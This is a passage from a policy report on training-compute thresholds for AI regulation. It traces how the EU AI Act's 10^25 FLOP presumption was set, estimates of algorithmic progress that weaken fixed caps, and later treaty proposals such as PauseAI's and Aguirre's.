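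The centre proposed its own compromise, with two tiers but no FLOP figure. A model would enter the upper tier once it had a demonstrated impact on society, measured for example by its paying customers or by the number of applications built on it. The EU's new AI Office would choose the threshold. This avoids Google's objection that compute is a poor indicator of harm. It doesn't avoid Google's objection that user numbers become known only after release, and a model could cause harm before its customers were counted.

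### The draft of 28 November

The Commission circulated a tiered compromise on 19 November. Nine days later the Spanish presidency sent the member states a version with numbers in it, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It created a category called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale, and offered three ways into it:

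- The model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. The draft presumed this of any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.
- The model has a significant impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach. The draft presumed this once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it.
- The AI Office decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

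The list doesn't make clear whether a model had to meet one condition or several, but the next article required developers to notify the Commission if their model met the first or the second. A popular model could therefore enter the category on its customer numbers alone, even if it was trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP.

The Council's document does not explain the choice of 10^26. Biden's order had used the same figure four weeks earlier, so the drafters probably took it from there.

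### The draft of 6 December

The European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dated 6 December, the day the final round of talks began, starts the presumption at 10^25 instead of 10^26. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) reported the change on 7 December, citing the news site Euractiv, which had seen a compromise document. The negotiators announced a deal on the whole Act on 8 December.

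Several other provisions changed along with the number:

| | 28 November draft | 6 December draft | Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption of high-impact capabilities | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP |
| 10,000 business users | Enough to enter the category | One factor in a decision by officials | One factor in a decision by officials |
| Who must evaluate their models | All general-purpose developers | Only developers in the upper tier | Only developers in the upper tier |
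| Changing the number | Commission may, by implementing act | Commission may, by delegated act | Commission must when necessary, by delegated act |

The last row concerns who controls later changes. The presidency preferred implementing acts because they give member states more say, but it told the member states that it might have to concede this to the Parliament.

The December draft also counts the "cumulative" compute used for training, a word missing from the November text. This makes it harder for a developer to stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. Both drafts define a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers. Neither specifies a precision, so both avoid the mistake in Miotti and Wasil's treaty, which counted only 32-bit operations. But read literally, both would exclude training steps done in integer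 arithmetic, which Biden's order had counted.

### Why the number fell tenfold

No known document explains the change. The December draft does not justify the new figure. A few days after the deal, the European Commission published *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a set of questions and answers. One question was why 10^25 was appropriate, but the answer does not mention that the figure had recently been ten times higher.

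In its answer, the European Commission explained that the 10^25 threshold "captures the currently most advanced GPAI models" (general-purpose AI models), namely GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. The Commission added that nobody yet understood the capabilities of such models well enough, and that they could pose systemic risks. This is the clearest official statement in 2023 that a government chose its threshold by looking at GPT-4. The American threshold, by contrast, was probably meant to exceed every existing model.

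The Commission was certain about GPT-4 and hedged only about Gemini, although Epoch AI's range for GPT-4 starts slightly below 10^25.

Given this stated purpose, the EU may have lowered the threshold because a presumption set at 10^26 would probably have covered no model on the market, leaving the new category empty. Somebody may have pointed this out between the two drafts.

Changes to the other provisions could explain the lower threshold just as well. Under the November draft, GPT-4 could have entered the category through its large number of business users, without exceeding the compute threshold. The December draft made the user count one factor among several, so if the negotiators still wanted GPT-4 to be covered automatically, they had to lower the compute threshold. The duty to evaluate models also moved to the upper tier, so a threshold that left that tier empty would have meant that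 no developer had to evaluate its models.

Bargaining may also have played a part. The Parliament wanted binding rules that applied to real models, while the French government was worried about companies like Mistral. A threshold of 10^25 could satisfy both, since the rules would cover OpenAI's best model and probably Google's, but few others. These explanations are compatible, and none is based on a negotiator's own account.

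The Commission held a press conference on the Monday after the deal. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act* drew on TechCrunch's report of the event and concluded that it was still "completely unclear" who the strictest rules would apply to. The headline reflects a practical difficulty, since the law had to rely on developers to count their own operations and report the result.

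### The case for 10^24

Two days after the deal, the law professor Philipp Hacker argued in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023) that 10^25 was too high, because as far as he knew only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it. He asked the Commission to use its new power to lower the threshold to 10^24, which he expected to cover GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard. In his view, these models already showed systemic risks.

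Hacker's main argument was economic. A flaw in a model passes into every product built on it, so it is cheaper for one developer to fix it than for a thousand customers to fix it separately. He cited a study by The Future Society, a think tank, which estimated that compliance for a 10^24 model would cost about 1 percent of its total development cost. He thought that Mistral and its German competitor Aleph Alpha could and should afford that.

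The Commission and Hacker used the category for different purposes. The law defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and in December 2023 GPT-3.5 was no longer one of them, however much harm it could do. On that definition, 10^25 was a sensible threshold. Hacker wanted the heavier duties to cover any model dangerous enough to need them, whether or not a better model existed. His case therefore depends on showing that models of GPT-3.5's class posed serious risks. In the statement he mostly asserts this, naming malware and biological and chemical terrorism.

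He went further on open models, whose parameters anyone can download. He recommended prohibiting developers from openly releasing models trained with about 10^23 FLOP or more, because users can easily remove the safety training from a downloaded model. GPT-3 would have exceeded that threshold. Even this ban would not have capped training compute, since a developer could still have trained such a model and sold access to it online.

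### How Article 51 works

Article 51 of the adopted Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A model with such capabilities counts as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. According to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), its developer must evaluate the model, run adversarial tests on it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents to the Commission and protect the model against theft.

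A developer planning a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP must notify the AI Office before the model is finished, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the Act assumes developers know in advance whether they will meet the threshold, because they have to reserve computing capacity for a large run.

The developer can then argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the model stays in the systemic-risk category unless the Commission is convinced.

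The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, say one trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the models above it. It can do so on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. It considers factors such as the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. It has said that autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive for models that run AI agents. This power partly answers Google's complaint that a compute threshold misses small but dangerous models. But designation takes effort and evidence, whereas the presumption for models above the threshold applies automatically.

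The November draft's reach criterion still appears in the recitals, which explain the purpose of an EU law. *Recital 111* says a model should count as posing systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities or a significant impact on the market because of its reach, but Article 51 no longer treats reach as a separate automatic test. The recital also says that people may understand a model's full capabilities better only after its release, which helps explain why the law starts from something that can be measured before then.

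These rules do not limit how much compute a developer may use. The Commission also said in its December 2023 questions and answers that the obligations do not apply to research, development and prototyping before a model is released on the market. A cap on training would have to apply at that stage. Treaty drafters who use 10^25 as the threshold for a ban adopt the number without the developer's right to rebut the presumption or the Commission's power to designate smaller models.

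### The 2025 guidelines and a lower number

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. In a consultation that April, the European Commission (2025) said it planned to publish guidelines in May or June clarifying whom the rules covered. It published them in July. The guidelines left 10^25 unchanged but added a second, much lower threshold for deciding whether a model counts as general-purpose.

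The April draft set this lower criterion at 10^22 FLOP, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025). The July version raised it to 10^23. A model above that amount counts as general-purpose only if it can also perform a wide range of tasks. Digital Magazin's *Neu* (in German) explains that a large model built solely for weather forecasting or transcription therefore does not qualify. Developers of general-purpose models below 10^25 have the lighter duties of documenting the model, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content.

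The lower number may go back to the negotiations of 2023. The draft of 6 December suggested that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, could count as general-purpose. By the usual formula, training a model with a billion parameters takes 10^22 FLOP for about 1.7 trillion tokens and 10^23 for about 17 trillion. Both are large amounts of data, so the parameter count alone doesn't favor either April's figure of 10^22 or July's of 10^23. The higher figure exempts more small developers.

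Under the EU's two thresholds, GPT-3 and Qwen3-8B are large enough to count as general-purpose models but fall well short of the presumption of systemic risk. The November 2023 treaty would have regulated training above 10^21 FLOP, a hundredth of the EU's lower threshold of 10^23.

Under the Commission's draft approach, a company that used more than a third of 10^25 FLOP to modify somebody else's systemic-risk model would take on the duties of a developer of such a model. That threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than Google used to train PaLM from scratch. According to Pinsent Masons, the AI Office knew of no modification that large.

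### Calls to change 10^25

By June 2025, industry was asking for a higher threshold, arguing that 10^25 no longer matched how companies train models and had come to cover too broad a range of them. Industry also objected to counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, saying that developers cannot isolate how much of it went into the data they ended up using.

The European Commission's stated purpose supports the first of these requests. In later questions and answers on general-purpose models, the Commission said that it may update the threshold so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models". It also estimated that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros, and noted that only a handful of companies were then developing such models. If many companies now do, a threshold meant for the most advanced models should go up.

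In December 2023, the Commission said that the threshold could move in either direction, and it mentioned changes in the computing power needed for a given level of performance. More efficient training would point to a lower threshold. Which way the threshold should move therefore depends on whether the EU wants to monitor the leading models of the day or every model at least as capable as the leading ones of 2023. Article 51 fits the first aim better, since it requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". But it also lists improvements in algorithms and hardware among the reasons for a change.

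In February 2026 the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold, according to an internal note seen by the news service MLex and described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note gave less priority to updating the criteria for systemic risk. This would leave the Commission more dependent on the compute figure, because those criteria guide its decisions about models below the threshold.

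Two months later the Commission had still not committed to a new number. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the following months. He saw a conflict between keeping the law current and keeping it predictable. A company that has already hired staff and set up tests for a model above 10^25 has reason to want the threshold to stay the same, while a company about to cross it would prefer a higher one.

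The EU amended the Act in July 2026 with a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, which mainly postponed the rules for high-risk uses. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* does not list the compute threshold among the principal changes, and Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* reports that the duties for the largest models stayed on schedule.

The threshold matters more now that the Commission can enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Three weeks later, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. As of early December 2026, the presumption still appears to begin at 10^25, with no reported amendment.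 Article 51 requires the Commission to change the figure "when necessary" but sets no deadline and no formula for deciding when that is.

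## 2024 to 2026: why a fixed number admits more capable models each year

The EU's threshold has stayed at 10^25 FLOP since December 2023, but developers can now train far more capable models with that much compute than they could then. Researchers call this improvement algorithmic progress and usually measure it by how much the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year. If that compute falls by a factor of three each year, a developer capped at 10^24 FLOP can match after one year a model that previously took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and after two years one that took 9 × 10^24.

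Some of the improvements are simple. In 2022, researchers found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) calculates that correcting this cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of two to four in the largest runs. Better training data also reduces the compute needed, and most estimates include it in algorithmic progress too.

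### How fast the required compute falls

The most widely cited estimate is that training becomes about three times more efficient each year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues derived it from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, comparing how well each predicted text from Wikipedia and another standard collection. They fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and training token contributes more to performance over time. The compute needed for a fixed level of accuracy halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. The 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to annual factors of 6.3 to 1.8. The estimate covers only pre-training, not what developers do to a model afterwards.

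Predicting text is not the same as solving problems, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked at general capability. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 standard tests into a single score, on which GPT-4 has 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. They then related a model's score C to its training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain from using more compute, and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared small and large models from the same family, which share methods and data, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. That has the same effect as multiplying the compute by:

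e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

This gives a central estimate of a factor of six a year, but it depends heavily on k, which comes from only 12 Llama models. The first two Llama generations imply a factor of four or five, and the third implies 20. Including statistical error widens the range to between 1 and 50.

Some estimates of algorithmic progress leave out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, because the larger model's compute contributes to the result but isn't counted. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, includes them because it estimates how quickly other developers can match a capability that already exists. Those developers know the capability is achievable, and they can train on the leading model's outputs.

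Scher used an index that averages ten tests. For each score level, he drew a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them. On the median line, the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year. An average weighted toward the levels he trusted most gives a factor of 57, which he rounds to 60.

Some of the lines are based on very few models. At one score level, the required compute appears to fall by a factor of 30,000 a year. The first model to reach that level, xAI's Grok 3, used an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less, but not because someone had found a tenfold improvement in that week. Without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the average yearly reduction drops to a factor of 44, while the median stays at 16. Newer models may also score well partly because their developers prepared them for these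 tests. Scher's overall estimate is that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls by a factor of 20 a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

The falling cost of running finished models suggests a lower rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that, excluding savings from cheaper hardware, efficiency on a fixed task improves at close to the pre-training rate of about three times a year.

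Anson Ho, listed first on the papers behind the estimates of three and six, now guesses that the rate is 10 times a year including post-training, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he admits that his guess might change from day to day.

### When 10^24 FLOP is enough to match GPT-4

Suppose that GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP with the methods of 2022, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate. The cap in the November 2023 draft treaty was a twentieth of that. The time until a developer can match GPT-4 without exceeding the cap is:

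years = ln 20 ÷ ln (yearly factor)

All three studies date models by when they came out, so the table counts from GPT-4's release in March 2023.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.7 | December 2025 |
| 6 times | 1.7 | November 2024 |
| 16 times | 1.1 | April 2024 |
| 60 times | 0.7 | December 2023 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a model trained under the cap could match GPT-4's capabilities in less than three years. At the fastest, this would have been possible about a month after the treaty draft appeared.

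Scher's data suggest that neither extreme is right for GPT-4, which scores 21.5 on his index. The compute required to score at least 20 fell by a factor of 8.6 a year between March 2023 and July 2025. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP would have been enough to reach that score after 1.4 years, in August 2024. His higher figures combine this level with others, and the compute required for most of those fell faster.

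Actual models support a rate above three times a year. MIRI estimates that R1, the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a fifth of GPT-4's compute, and describes it as near the frontier. At three times a year, that much compute would have been enough to match GPT-4 by about September 2024, but R1 considerably outperformed GPT-4. By September 2025, the gap was wider. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, scored 65.9 on the index where GPT-4 scores 21.5.

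A cap of 10^25 FLOP would have prohibited GPT-4 in 2023 but allowed both DeepSeek models two years later. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would have prohibited the DeepSeek models too, though a developer would have needed only a fourfold reduction in training compute to get under it.

Developers have also made large gains below 10^24 FLOP. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out seven and a half months apart. The newer model does better on tests, though it took only about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, roughly a tenth as much as the older one. Before post-training, the two are about equal. The newer model's higher scores come from reasoning at length before it answers, which makes it more expensive to run than the older model, even though it is smaller.

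In December 2025, Scher predicted that by the end of September 2026 somebody would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A commenter who considered his method unreliable forecast 3 × 10^23, which would still be a thirteenfold fall in the required compute in one year. On either forecast, a developer could train a model of that quality while staying well under the treaty's original cap.

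Efficiency gains also make a cap harder to enforce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if efficiency triples each year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later. Inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

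### Whether progress would continue under a cap

These estimates all come from years when developers could make training runs as large as they liked. Progress might be slower under a cap, because some improvements save more compute in larger runs.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Most of the efficiency gains in the study came from the switch to transformers and the 2022 correction to the balance of model size and data. If that holds generally, part of the apparent stream of inventions comes from developers applying a few old ideas in ever larger runs, and a cap would stop runs from growing.

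However, none of the experiments behind this finding exceeded 10^18 FLOP, so the conclusions about runs of 10^23 FLOP are extrapolations. Ho also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is the more likely explanation, and a limit on operations does not stop developers from improving their data.

A cap would also slow catching up, since nobody could train larger models for others to learn from. Existing large models would remain unless the treaty banned them too, as the 2023 draft did.

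The capability scores give a rough idea of how much a cap would slow progress. The scores of leading models rose by about 0.55 a year, and Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that better methods and data alone would have raised them by about 0.3 a year. GPT-5 scores 1.05 higher than GPT-4. If the world had frozen training compute at GPT-4's level in March 2023, developers would have reached GPT-5's score after about three and a half years, in the autumn of 2026, instead of in August 2025. The estimate for progress at fixed compute ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 a year, so reaching that score could have taken between two and ten years.

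A cap should therefore work better against capabilities that nobody has reached than against existing ones. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that frontier progress came mainly from a nearly 5,000-fold growth in training compute, while the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000.

### Capability from post-training and inference

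Developers increasingly improve models after pre-training, through reinforcement learning and by letting them reason for longer before answering. Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models improved on difficult science and mathematics questions about as much as they would have with ten times more training compute. On the index that Scher used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores about 50 with extended reasoning and 41 without it.

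Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out half a year earlier. Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, against 2.09 for GPT-4.5, a larger gain than from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. It also performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, released a month before it, with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If a government had set a cap just above GPT-4.5's training compute to stop anything stronger, OpenAI could still have trained GPT-5 legally.

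Inference compute, which a finished model uses when it runs, can partly replace training compute. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes a common assumption that a developer can halve one and double the other without changing performance. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives an illustrative example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass, but may take only 10^24 if the model reasons for longer or produces many answers and combines them. On the halving-and-doubling assumption, that hundredfold reduction in training compute would require a hundred times more compute for every answer.

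This cost deters some uses more than others. A hundredfold increase would matter to a company that answers millions of questions a day, but it might not matter to a criminal who needs one good answer. Scher cites a study in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. A limit on training compute can't prevent people from substituting inference for training, and *Beyond Training* finds that none of the legal thresholds it examined imposes any duty on inference.

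### How many models have passed 10^25 and 10^26

More models also exceed the fixed thresholds each year because developers' budgets have grown along with their efficiency. Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that may have reached that level. In December 2023, the European Commission expected the threshold to cover GPT-4 and probably Gemini. The list now includes models from Mistral, Nvidia and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

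Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI puts Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26. Its figure for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, is speculative, and the plausible range starts at 5 × 10^25, so training that model may have taken less than 10^26. Grok 4 came out too late for the list, but Epoch AI has put it at about 5 × 10^26. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the largest training runs have "likely exceeded" 10^26, but doesn't give a count.

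Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects, in its central scenario, about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its 2027 projection ranges from 10 to 80, depending mainly on investment and on how many companies stay near the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold, which is lower, by the end of 2028.

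Algorithmic progress also makes training compute harder to estimate. Epoch AI declined to infer the compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from its test scores because newer models reach the same scores with less compute than older ones, so the estimate would have been too high.

### Updating a filter and updating a cap

Sara Hooker objected in 2024 that compute metrics had no clear scientific support as a proxy for risk. MIRI supports a cap but concedes much of this, citing her work to acknowledge that the link between operations and danger is uncertain, that the gains from post-training and inference are poorly understood, and that the rules for counting operations are unsettled. R1 and GPT-5 have since made the first two points harder to dismiss.

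Heim published his defence of thresholds before Hooker's paper came out, but it answers much of her criticism because he wants the number only to trigger closer scrutiny. He doesn't assume that algorithmic progress requires a lower threshold, but he thinks the number is easy to change if it does. He also thinks the EU's AI Act should not list more efficient hardware as a reason for changing its threshold. Cheaper chips let more developers reach 10^25 FLOP, but they don't make a model trained with that much compute more capable.

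Matteo Pistillo, Heim and two co-authors take the same position in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. They call a threshold "a filter and a trigger" and want a mechanism for updating it. *Beyond Training*, which Pistillo later wrote with Pablo Villalobos, identifies four ways to get around a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a trained model, and using more compute for inference. It treats these as loopholes for lawmakers to close and does not conclude that thresholds should be abandoned.

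*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) gives the defenders some support. A model with more pre-training compute often does worse than one with less, but the best performance that developers achieve after post-training rises consistently with compute. It is therefore still sensible for a regulator to look first at the largest models.

This last finding also helps the case for a cap, since it suggests that limiting compute holds down the best performance attainable at any given time. The rest of the defence is less useful to supporters of a cap. A regulator that uses a threshold as a filter can add other tests to catch models that the threshold misses, as the European Commission can when it designates a model below 10^25 FLOP. Under a cap, somebody can legally train a dangerous model below the limit before any test reveals the danger, and MIRI warns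 that the model may then be impossible to contain.

Tests can still help to decide when to lower a cap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a worldwide system for blocking training runs above a limit, which an expert panel would regularly revise. The panel would track broad capability tests and lower the limit whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than before. It would therefore learn that the limit was too high from a model that already existed. The paper recommends a substantial safety margin, which would help with this delay, although the reason it gives is that the tests are imprecise.

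How far below the dangerous level a cap must start depends on how fast algorithms improve and how often the cap is reviewed. Suppose that a dangerous model would take 10^25 FLOP with today's methods, and that governments review the cap once a year, as the 2023 draft treaty proposed. To be safe until the next review, the cap would have to start at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the required compute falls by a factor of 3 each year, 1.7 × 10^24 if it falls by a factor of 6, 6 × 10^23 for a factor of 16, and 1.7 × 10^23 for a factor of 60. Uncertainty about algorithmic progress alone therefore changes the appropriate cap by a factor of 20.

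Lowering a cap is also politically harder than raising a reporting threshold. When the EU raises its threshold to keep up with the frontier, it relieves companies of duties. When governments lower a cap, they forbid training runs that were legal the year before, and any country that has invested in such runs has a reason to refuse. MIRI's draft agreement would also restrict research into better training methods, to reduce the need for such revisions.

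## 2024 to 2026: proposals that set their limits near or above the frontier

The treaty drafts of 2023 would have outlawed models that millions of people already used. Several later proposals set their initial limits near or above the compute used to train the largest models of their day, so at first they would forbid few or no training runs. Most that name a number use 10^25 FLOP, the EU's figure, and one sets the limit as high as 10^27 FLOP.

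### PauseAI's definition of "more powerful than GPT-4"

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) kept the demand of the March 2023 open letter but added a definition. The October 2024 version of its proposal calls for a treaty that would permit the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 only "if their safety can be guaranteed". A model falls under this rule if it meets any one of three conditions:

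- more than 10^12 parameters
- more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute
- expected capabilities beyond GPT-4's

In practice this is a ban, since nobody can currently give such a guarantee. PauseAI accepts that the problem may be unsolvable, in which case the ban would be permanent.

If the usual estimates are right, GPT-4's training used about twice as much compute as each of the first two limits allows. A company that repeated OpenAI's training run would break the rule, although its model would be no more powerful than GPT-4. PauseAI doesn't explain why it chose 10^25. It may have borrowed the number from the European Commission, which had said ten months earlier that a threshold of 10^25 captures GPT-4. But a threshold that captures GPT-4 is too low for a rule that is supposed to start just above it.

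The parameter condition can be much stricter than the compute condition. A mixture-of-experts model that has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 30 billion at a time takes about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. It would be illegal even though its training used only roughly a quarter of the compute limit. The third condition would catch efficient models such as DeepSeek's R1, which outperformed GPT-4 with about a fifth of GPT-4's compute. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, PauseAI itself notes that capabilities are hard to predict and that this condition may be hard to enforce.

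PauseAI also wants an international agency to approve every training run above a certain size, and suggests one billion parameters as an example. Training a model of that size on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or two weeks on a single H100. Hobbyists would therefore need approval, even though the ban itself would start near GPT-4.

The 4 February 2025 version of PauseAI's proposal, preserved on another website, opens with a call for a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems". The opening line no longer names GPT-4. By then, several companies had trained models stronger than GPT-4.

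### The advice before the Seoul summit

Before the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit*. It asked governments to regulate models trained with at least that much compute as high-risk and to prohibit developers from releasing them openly, because someone who downloads a model can misuse it at little cost.

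The think tank's rule would still have let companies train models above the threshold. Two months after the summit, Meta openly released Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the rule, Meta could have trained the model and sold access to it but could not have published its parameters. The think tank wanted to ban the development of only one kind of AI, "long-term planning agents", which carry out complex plans and may form goals that people can't see. That ban would apply regardless of compute and last until developers could prove such agents safe.

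The think tank gave two reasons for 10^25. First, it said the number built on existing rules, the American order's 10^26 and the EU's 10^25, and a shared figure would give countries a consistent baseline. Second, it said 10^25 represented the "unknown frontier", beyond which nobody knew how capable or safe a model would be. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, the second reason was already out of date, because GPT-4 had passed 10^25 and people had been using it for over a year.

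In an opening note, the think tank advised governments to raise the threshold once they considered models above it safe, while in the main text it advised them to lower the threshold periodically as algorithms and hardware improved. Governments could do both by raising the threshold to the size of the largest model they trust, then reducing it each year to allow for better methods. But the think tank offered no rule for combining the two instructions, and a government that trusted GPT-4 could have argued for a higher threshold straight away.

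### Plans that rely less on the number

Andrea Miotti, who had co-written the treaty with the 10^24 cap, published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024 with Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport. They sought a response to the risk of human extinction that would last at least 20 years and that countries would agree on, so that no single power imposed it. Under their plan, regulators would license AI development, restrict AI that improves itself and allow deployment only after a developer has made a valid case that the system is safe. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) describes the plan as sending all frontier development through a single international body, with categorical prohibitions where his own plan has graduated restrictions. He endorses it but thinks it would take more political will than his own plan.

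Bilge also proposed the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, under which only a joint international laboratory could develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could go above 2.5 × 10^25. The upper limit is about 1.2 times Epoch AI's central estimate of GPT-4's training compute, so the laboratory could have reproduced GPT-4 but hardly gone beyond it. That may explain why the limit isn't a round power of ten, though this is an inference.

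These figures come from *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a March 2025 review by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten. They found that treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds than laws. Their comparison slightly overstates the gap because they list Miotti and Wasil's treaty at 10^21 FLOP, where regulation would begin, rather than 10^24, where the ban would begin.

Scholefield and colleagues propose their own treaty, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, and deliberately leave its compute threshold unspecified. Government AI safety institutes would set the threshold, revise it and decide which operations count toward it. They would test models above it periodically during development. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the country concerned would have to make the developer pause. *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, a summary by Existential Risk Observatory, where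 Scholefield and Barten work, also rejects any exemption for an international laboratory. The institutes could require developers to prove that risks stay below a stated level. The summary mentions the American nuclear regulator's goal for new reactors, a chance of core damage below one in 10,000 per year.

A badly chosen number would do less harm in this treaty than in a cap, because crossing the threshold leads to tests and only a bad result stops the training. But the treaty depends on those tests being reliable, and Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. They also cite a researcher named Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology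 may not be able to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti suggests designing tests that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts to make a bioweapon. A government that waited for evidence this strong might be late to pause a model.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, rejects such tests as the trigger for a pause because they can't reveal dangers that nobody has thought of. It calls for hardware that makes forbidden runs technically impossible, such as chips that stop after a set number of operations or can connect only to a fixed group of other chips. One of its eight authors, Joep Meindertsma, belongs to PauseAI.

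Despite these strict mechanisms, the paper doesn't commit to a number. It was first published in June 2025, and the September revision mentions 10^25 FLOP "as an initial ceiling" and 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster as examples that regulatory proposals often cite. It adds that crossing such figures would trigger more scrutiny, which makes them regulatory thresholds rather than ceilings. The examples match the EU's threshold for models and the American order's threshold for clusters.

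If governments had banned training above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, the limit would have been well below the frontier, since more than 30 models had already reached that level.

### Aguirre's two caps

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute published his essay in March 2025 under his own name, not as the institute's position. He argues that governments should prevent AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and above all the runaway improvement that could follow from it. He proposes two hard but adjustable limits. No AI output could draw on more than 10^27 FLOP in total, and no model could run faster than 10^20 FLOP/s. Training or deploying a model beyond either limit would be illegal until countries agreed to lift the cap.

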